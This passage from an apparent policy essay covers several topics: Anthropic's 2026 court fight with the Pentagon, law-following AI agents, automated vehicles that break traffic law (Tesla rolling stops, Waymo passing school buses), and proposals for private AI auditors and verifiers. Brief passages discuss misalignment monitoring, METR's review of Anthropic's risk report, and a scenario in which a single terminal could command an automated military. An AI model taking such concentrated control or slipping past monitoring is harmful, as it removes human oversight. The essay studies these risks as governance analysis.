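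Challenges under the two statutes Hegseth had invoked go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. Lin also said the Pentagon could buy AI from another company.

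The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology fell within the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings can both stand because they apply different statutes, but they show very different degrees of trust in the secretary.

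On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

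### Lawful uses and unlawful orders

In this dispute, the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic's bans applied even where a use was lawful. The dispute was therefore not about whether an AI should obey illegal orders, though people sometimes describe it that way. The table compares the two sides' terms with the behaviour of a law-following agent that has no other limits.

| Order | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful uses" | Law-following agent |
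|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse foreign intelligence lawfully | Allowed | Allowed | Complies |
| Carry out mass surveillance of Americans that no law forbids | Banned | Allowed | Complies |
| Carry out mass surveillance that a statute plainly forbids | Banned | Not allowed | Refuses |
| Carry out mass surveillance that OLC calls lawful and a court probably wouldn't | Banned | Allowed, if the government's reading counts | Depends on whose reading counts |

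Anthropic's ban avoids the problem in the last row because it doesn't depend on what the law is. The Pentagon's clause doesn't resolve the problem, and the government's own lawyers will probably decide it unless a contract names someone else.

A contractual ban also differs from a refusal built into the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. By contrast, the two disputed bans never stopped Claude from doing anything.

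Other developers seem to have accepted the Pentagon's clause. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and the January memo made the clause compulsory for new contracts. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. An internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken the business.

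The two approaches are hard to rank from their wording alone. A technical layer that blocks some requests could restrain the military more than a contractual ban that nobody can monitor, if the developer controls the layer and the government can't switch it off. If Congress authorised mass surveillance, OpenAI would have to choose between the red line in its Model Spec and a contract that allows any lawful use.

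### A company's veto and a government's certificate

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This fear has some basis. According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a commander who has to phone a company during an attack is in an absurd position, even if the company always agrees. Voters also can't remove Amodei. And because only a few developers make models this capable, a government can't always replace one that refuses.

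Others fear that the government will certify its own conduct as lawful. A promise of lawful use restrains the Pentagon only if someone outside the department can find a use unlawful, and the designation of Anthropic shows how little self-certification can involve. The California case depended partly on a statute that required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth wrote that none was, but Lin found nothing in the record discussing any alternative. The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The government called these errors harmless.

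The two fears aren't equally relevant to law-following AI. An agent that refuses only unlawful orders gives its developer much less power than Anthropic's bans did, because the agent must comply with every clearly lawful order. The developer still gains some power over disputed orders, since it trains the model that interprets the law.

The D.C. Circuit's decision may discourage developers from offering even that. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A law-following agent sometimes does this by design. If a secretary can exclude a supplier over such unpredictability, a developer whose agent might reject an OLC memo risks losing the government's business. That gives the developer a reason to train its agents to accept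 official memos.

Following the law also wouldn't prevent everything that worried Anthropic. In another of Davidson's scenarios, officials with full lawful authority order an AI to connect the entire automated military to a single terminal. Anyone holding the terminal, even a thief, could then command all of it. No law forbids this, because legislators assumed that directing an army would always take many people, so a law-following agent would comply. A developer may notice such a gap in the law first, but Congress has a much better claim to fill it.

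### Courts, Congress and inspectors general

Federal courts don't give advisory opinions, so Rennick's agent couldn't ask one whether the memo was right. Congress has created something close to this for national security surveillance, which a special court often has to approve in advance. A similar court could rule on disputed orders to the government's AI agents. But the surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, so a new one would need a lawyer to argue that the agent should refuse.

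Judges may also be reluctant to take on this role. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Courts may be even more reluctant to supervise orders in the field than purchases.

Congress could set the thresholds before any agent is in use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate high-risk areas in which the executive branch must get congressional approval before deploying AI. It argues that legislators can't foresee every design choice but shouldn't leave all of them to the executive's good faith. As a condition of approval, Congress could require that military agents never use force against Congress or the courts, even if an OLC opinion would allow it.

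A majority loyal to the president might approve almost anything, and busy legislators may not look closely. The supply-chain statute required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress didn't ask for more.

Inspectors general can look more closely. They investigate federal agencies from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that interrogators had used waterboarding far more often than the agency had led OLC to expect. With an agent's log, an inspector could find such a gap between what a legal memo assumes and what happens in practice within a day. But inspectors can't stop an order, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice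 the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

An agent could therefore send a record to both the inspector general and a congressional committee whenever it refuses an order or obeys one despite doubting the official legal advice. The committee would then still have the record if the inspector general were dismissed. For most disputed orders, obeying OLC and reporting the doubt is probably the best compromise. It would not be enough for an order like Rennick's, because the committee might no longer be able to meet by the time the record arrived.

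### A mail truck in the traffic lane

Suppose the US Postal Service bought the routing agent for its mail trucks. The agent would have to decide whether the city's parking code applied to the trucks before estimating the harm of double-parking.

In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't punish a mail driver for lacking a state driving licence. Justice Holmes added that general traffic rules, such as how to turn at a street corner, might still apply where the federal government hadn't decided otherwise. The Postal Service has claimed broader immunity. In 2013, after traffic cameras in East Cleveland, Ohio, caught mail trucks speeding and running red lights, one of its lawyers said the Service was immune from local regulation.

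If the agent accepted the Postal Service's claim of immunity, p would be zero for every stop. All six million stops would pass, and none would officially count as a tolerated violation. The city could complain to the Postal Service's inspector general, write to its member of Congress or ask a court to reject the claim. Until one of them acted, the city's parking officers could keep writing tickets, but the Postal Service would not intend to pay them.

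## Automated vehicles: who decided how far they may break traffic law

An automated vehicle drives itself for all or part of a trip, so its maker has to decide in advance whether and when it may commit the small offences that human drivers commit every day. The mail trucks that ran red lights in East Cleveland had human drivers who could have chosen to stop. In 2014 an engineer on Google's driverless car project told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles per hour when the traffic around them was speeding, because driving much more slowly could be dangerous. Google had to choose that margin itself because no law specified it.

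### Tesla's rolling stop

Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, although American traffic law requires a full stop. On October 20, 2020, Tesla released software that let its cars roll through stop signs too. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla was then testing the system with a limited group of owners. It later described the feature to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

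The car could roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver faces a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour. It could do so only if the driver had enabled the feature, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, the car had sufficient visibility, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

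In the rule p × s ≤ c, p was 1 because a rolling stop is always illegal, and the conditions kept s low. Few arbiters will write a threshold this precise. Its weak point is the word "detect". If the cameras missed a child behind a parked van, the car would roll through as if the intersection were empty, although a full stop would have given the car and the driver another chance to detect the child.

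To turn on rolling stops, Tesla owners had to choose an "Assertive" driving style over milder ones such as "Chill", according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles*. The menu mentioned rolling stops, and news outlets reported this in early January 2022. NHTSA met Tesla on January 10 and 19, and on January 20 Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. An update over the internet disabled the feature, so owners didn't have to visit a garage.

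Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), and the company knew of no crashes or injuries. In its filing, Tesla acknowledged only that rolling stops may increase the risk of a collision, and did not estimate by how much.

Tesla loosened the threshold alone, without asking the regulator for a no-action letter or anything similar. Fifteen months later, two meetings with the regulator led Tesla to tighten it to zero. The second decision is easier to defend, but the people who cross at those intersections had no say in either.

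### Speeding as a setting

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles, partly because the software could respond too weakly to changes in the speed limit and didn't adequately account for drivers who set it to exceed the limit. In October 2025 the company revived a driving style called "Mad Max", and some drivers reported that it went well over the limit. NHTSA said it had contacted Tesla for information and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The same month, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or driven against the direction of traffic.

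NHTSA's statement about responsibility resembles the delivery company's instruction that drivers must park legally. The developer offers an illegal option, and the customer who selects it is legally responsible. Responsibility can't be assigned this way once the car has no driver.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) suggests that nobody at the company had chosen this behavior.

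Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August it released an update that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17 they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that remaining stopped for the bus took priority.

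Tesla wrote down its threshold, but Waymo's shifted because an update to one part of the software upset the balance between obeying a law and helping other traffic. A company that tests only its legal rules after an update would miss this kind of change.

Waymo's internal Safety Board decided in December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers at this, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Comparing the cars with human drivers is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it is a poor way to judge legality because passing a school bus illegally is still a violation however many people do it.

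The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment" and declined. Waymo therefore decided how much risk the pupils would bear while it waited to see whether its fix had worked.

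The repair doesn't seem to have worked fully. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on January 12 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update. The review covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is separately investigating the Austin incidents.

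Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is somewhat encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

### Nobody to ticket

Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so police there can ticket the owner. California tied citations for driving offences to a "driver", and police took this to mean that they couldn't ticket a car without one, according to Wheelfront. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go.

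Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a vehicle's manufacturer. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the procedure. An officer who sees a violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming and leave the notice with the registration papers in the car. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous. If the manufacturer doesn't, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

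The DMV therefore relies on the accused company to forward the notice. The notice carries no fine, but the company can lose its permit for repeated or serious violations.

The missing fine may matter less than it seems, because parking fines evidently haven't stopped Waymo's parking violations. Parking officers can ticket a car without knowing who drove it, and San Francisco's have fined Waymo for years. The company received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by July 19, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026, but the fleet grew too, so each car may not be parking any worse. Fines for the 2025 and 2026 tickets totaled $957,008, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026).

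A permit gives the state far more influence than fines do. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, including those outside the DMV's jurisdiction. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Driving into construction zones is more dangerous than parking illegally, so Waymo might have reacted strongly anyway. Still, the company could keep operating after paying fines, but not after losing a permit.

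### Three questions for the British public

In late 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, opened a public consultation on automated vehicles. They asked whether such a vehicle should ever mount the pavement (sidewalk), exceed the speed limit, or "edge through" pedestrians so that anyone who didn't move might be hurt. These were examples meant to help the commissions learn more generally when a vehicle may or must depart from the rules, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*.

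The table draws on the analysis of responses published by the Scottish Law Commission.

| Departure from the rules | Responses |
|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 of 124 in favour |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 64 of 124 in favour |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing | 46 of 124 in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit within the usual tolerance | Of 123, about 60 said never and about as many said sometimes |
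| Edge through pedestrians | Of 125, about 60 strongly against and about 30 in favour, mostly with limits |

The respondents chose to take part, and many were insurers, developers, lawyers or campaign groups, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the counts, which don't measure public opinion.

Under British police guidance, officers generally don't act until a driver exceeds the limit by 10 percent plus 2 miles per hour, which means 35 in a 30 zone. Supporters of a tolerance for automated vehicles argued that a car moving slower than surrounding traffic can cause collisions. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that the police margin exists because measuring equipment is imprecise and officers concentrate on serious offences. The Crown Prosecution Service agreed that the margin concerns enforcement and doesn't permit anyone to speed. Another respondent,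 Transport Systems Catapult, predicted that manufacturers would compete to use the whole margin, so the top of it would become the new limit.

The opponents had the better argument about whether to copy the police margin. An automated vehicle can hold its speed more precisely than a person can, so copying the margin would turn an allowance for human error into permission to drive faster. Their position means accepting near-perfect enforcement, which motorists may not want. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists and found that 68 percent would let automated vehicles speed to keep traffic flowing and 85 percent would allow it for safety. But the poll left out people who don't drive, who bear much of the danger.

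The third question shocked many respondents. Charles Fox, a researcher who uses game theory to study how vehicles and pedestrians interact, gave the strongest defence of edging. He argued that if people know a car will always yield, they will step in front of it every time and it will never get anywhere, so the car needs to pose some small but credible threat. Several respondents preferred warning sounds, and one suggested spraying water.

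Many respondents wanted a human in the vehicle to make the difficult decisions. London's Metropolitan Police thought software should always obey the law and leave any deviation to the person in charge. This arrangement resembles an office agent's approval queue, and both fail when no one is available to ask.

### An "acceptably low risk" of breaking the law

In January 2022, after three rounds of consultation, the commissions recommended a new statute. They wanted to move legal responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives from the human to the company behind the system, as TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* reports. They also recommended that the government publish a safety standard.

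Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Before a vehicle may drive itself on British roads, the transport secretary must find that it can do so "safely and legally". The Act defines travelling legally as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it doesn't require perfect obedience. Parliament has therefore written a violation threshold into law without specifying a number.

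The government is setting out the details in a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains ten draft principles. Under the first, vehicles should comply with traffic laws, speed limits and the Highway Code, with no stated margin for speeding. The safety standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the department considers higher than the standard of an average driver.

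The tenth principle may restrict tolerance for violations more than the first. If a developer uses data from human drivers, the data should represent people who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". Under that standard, a company couldn't defend a violation by showing that most people commit it, a defense that Waymo's comparison with human drivers at school buses might encourage.

The draft doesn't settle all the sample questions. One principle is to obey traffic law and another is to respond safely to emergency services, but neither covers the case where an ambulance can pass only if the car mounts the pavement. The department also decided against a numerical safety target, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Individual decisions to authorise vehicles will therefore probably determine what "acceptably low" means.

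The consultation was due to close on September 9, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

### Asking first or recalling later

| | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | The developer, in its software | Parliament, with details left to the transport secretary |
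| Openness | Tesla's full conditions appeared in a recall filing 15 months after release | Questions, answers and draft principles appeared before authorisation |
| Speed | Immediate release, with recalls following within months | About nine years from the first questions to the full framework |
| Errors | Happen on public roads | Delayed benefits, or a strict rule that fits badly |
| Correction | Software recalls and permit restrictions, with mixed results | Regulatory sanctions, not yet tested on a large fleet |

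The British route is more legitimate. A cyclist could object to speeding software before any company sold it, and the record includes opponents' arguments as well as manufacturers'. Of the 115 people and organisations that answered a question about developers' ethics policies, 71 wanted developers to be required to publish them. The American record depends on defects coming to light, so the public learns most about the thresholds that went wrong.

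The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own research, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If automated vehicles did as well in Britain, each year of consultation would mean injuries that the technology could have prevented. The figure comes from one company in a few American cities, and that company's cars were later driving past school buses. Even so, the reduction is large enough that a nine-year wait is hard to defend.

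The two routes could be combined. A regulator could require developers to publish every deliberate departure from traffic law when they release the software, in the form Tesla's filing eventually took. Residents could then object within weeks instead of waiting for a statute or a crash. The regulator would still need the power to order recalls, because publication wouldn't have revealed Waymo's school-bus problem, which Waymo didn't know about.

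### From cars to office and government agents

The trouble at school buses came from balancing finishing a task against obeying the law, which other agents also do. An update that makes a purchasing agent more helpful, for example, could shift that balance even if nobody edits its legal instructions. The British objection to copying the police's speeding margin also applies to basing such an agent's violation threshold on how often the law is enforced against people.

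Tesla could list its conditions because traffic law is narrow. A stop sign looks much the same in every American city, and the danger of rolling past one depends on a handful of facts. An office agent may deal with tax, privacy and employment law in one afternoon, and nobody could write seven conditions for each rule it might break. Listing conditions suits repetitive tasks, such as planning delivery stops, much better than general office work.

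Traffic violations are also visible. Austin's school buses carry cameras, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic. But if an AI agent unlawfully shares a customer's file, the only trace may be a log owned by the company.

NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, and no American agency has a comparable power over office agents in general. NHTSA's power depends on a safety risk, so it would be of little use against an illegal act that hurts nobody physically. Recalls also work best when the company controls every copy. Waymo owned all of its affected cars and updated them within 12 days, but a developer can't update an open-weight model on a customer's computers.

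Government AI agents pose a further problem. NHTSA is independent of the carmakers it regulates, but an official who tried to recall the Pentagon's AI agents would work for the same president as the Pentagon.

### A driverless van at the kerb

If the delivery company replaced its vans with driverless ones, it could no longer set impossible schedules and leave its drivers to park illegally. Its software would choose both the delivery stops and where to park. The city could still ticket the vans, but San Francisco's experience suggests that the company might pay the fines rather than change where its vans park.

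NHTSA would probably not order a recall over three minutes of double parking unless it caused crashes. Under the British draft, planning such a stop where the law forbids it would conflict with the first principle. But if the transport secretary accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk of a mistaken infraction at each stop, a fleet making six million stops a year could still park illegally about 6,000 times.

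## Outside verifiers and certification delegated to private bodies

If a transport secretary accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of an infraction at each stop, somebody has to check that the van's software stays within it. To be 95 percent sure, a tester needs about 3,000 test stops without an infraction, and has to start again when the developer updates the model. Few city governments have the staff for this. Some scholars and legislators therefore want the state to set the result that AI systems must achieve and to supervise licensed private bodies that test whether they achieve it.

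### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that write technical standards lack a public mandate. Engineers could set standards for steamboat boilers in the 1830s because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree more about when a hiring system discriminates, yet a private standards organisation has published a document on how to measure bias in AI. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read fourteen such standards.

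In a regulatory market, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, each with its own method of reaching that outcome. Every AI company must hire one of them and meet its requirements. A company in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

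Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on price and convenience. Hadfield and Clark hope that this competition will attract investment in better ways of testing AI. They rely on the licence to stop regulators from competing on leniency. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, because a private regulator that fails the government's tests loses its whole market. That threat is only credible if the government can close a regulator without too much disruption. If three regulators each oversee a third of the industry, closing one leaves a third of the companies without a regulator, so Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting market shares and making it easy for companies to switch.

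One of Hadfield's sample outcomes, which is close to a violation threshold, is that a hiring tool should not produce disparities that would violate federal employment law "if litigated fully and fairly". The government would use the courts' standard, and private regulators would work out how to test for it. In the double-parking case, the outcome could be the city's limit of 40 stops a day per block. The city would then still decide how much double parking is tolerable, which is more legitimate than leaving that decision to the developer. But a private regulator that decides what counts as a stop would still set part of the threshold.

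The government also has to get the regulators' incentives right. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to compare ways of rewarding them. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies adapt to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators lose their reason to invest in better tests. In the model, it works better to pay every regulator except those that missed something they should have caught. The model assumes that the government can make every AI company hire a regulator, which no government has done so far.

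### SB 813, as proposed and as passed

California came close to trying a version of this. State Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 bill, SB 813, would have had the attorney general designate at least one private body to certify AI models, for three years at a time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that each applicant would have written its own plan for certifying models, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not change. The attorney general could also have removed a certifier that misled the state, lost its independence from the industry or certified a model that then caused significant harm.

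Certification would have given a company a defence against almost any lawsuit for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified driverless vehicles but deploys them anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered any damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers would have a reason to lower their standards because they compete for clients. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, expected only a few bodies to qualify, including itself.

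McNerney first reduced the defence to a presumption of due care that a victim could rebut, and later dropped it, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A plan for a state commission to write safety standards was also added and later removed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write the rules for designating and removing "independent verification organizations". AI companies may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

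The final law is much fairer to victims, since an injured cyclist keeps the right to sue. But companies don't have to hire a verifier, and those that do get little more than evidence to use in court. Verifiers can also qualify without checking whether an AI system complies with state law, so the statute may produce many safety experts but none who test whether agents follow the law. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors and bars them from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters.

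Other legislators want to make audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, passed by the legislature in 2026, that requires annual outside audits of the largest developers. It also describes a federal discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), under which a federal center would license verifiers and could revoke the license of any that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The federal draft is the closest of these American proposals to Hadfield and Clark's design.

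### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve every new type of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the checking itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

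The FAA used to choose the engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. During the 2000s it moved to a system in which the manufacturer's own managers choose the engineers, who report to them. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees came to do this work, overseen by an FAA office of little more than 40 people.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

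An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of these employees perceived such pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency.

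Delegation was not the only cause. A regulator that does its own reviews still depends on what the company tells it. The FAA itself decided how much training pilots would need, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for that decision.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's certification unit, managers may not interfere with the unit's work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also examine a new safety-critical feature before delegating its review. In 2019 the FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. An expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its members but did not eliminate them. In September 2025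 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

The certifiers in SB 813 would not have been the developer's employees, so the developer's managers could not have denied them promotions. But a client can leave, and a certifier with three large clients may fear losing one about as much as an employee fears being denied a promotion.

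### What happens when someone else pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

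The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled fee and how much from the rechecks. Still, it suggests that California's ban on fees that depend on the result won't do enough, because a company that dislikes an audit can pay the full fee and hire another auditor the next year.

### AI auditors at the end of 2026

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, AI companies choose their own auditors. The first deadlines came on December 3. By December 31 each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that misses the date faces no penalty. Control standards and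 board reviews have deadlines in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will therefore pick their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check.

| Arrangement | Who licenses the verifier | Who hires it | What a good result earns | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Each government | The AI company | Good standing with the government | The government that licensed it |
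| SB 813 as proposed | Attorney general | The AI company | A defence against most injury lawsuits | Attorney general |
| SB 813 as passed | A state agency | The AI company, if it wants | Evidence in a lawsuit | The same agency |
| Federal draft | A federal center | The developer, twice a year | Compliance with the audit duty | The same center |
| White House accord | Nobody | The AI company | A kept promise | The AI company |

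Good auditors may also be hard to find. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They were opposing an auditing bill, so they had a reason to overstate the problem, but their complaint that auditors had no shared standards was fair.

Anthropic's own proposals differ in how they would regulate outside evaluators. The framework it published in June 2026 would require outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could publish their concerns. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and pool the money that pays them, much as in Gujarat. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According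 to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence under that bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

Without a licence, the government has nothing to take away from a bad evaluator. The developer can still stop hiring a good one.

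Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show what an outsider can achieve under voluntary arrangements. In October 2026, METR reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

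In November METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that an earlier risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

METR was willing to publish conclusions unwelcome to a company it depended on for access, which is a good sign of independence. But outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, and Anthropic decided how much of it they could see. The redactions may well have been justified, since publishing a method for faster AI research could do harm. A government official with the right to read the full version could judge whether they were. The Illinois bill gives the state's attorney general and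 emergency management agency access to the audit reports.

### Disclosing thresholds and registering models

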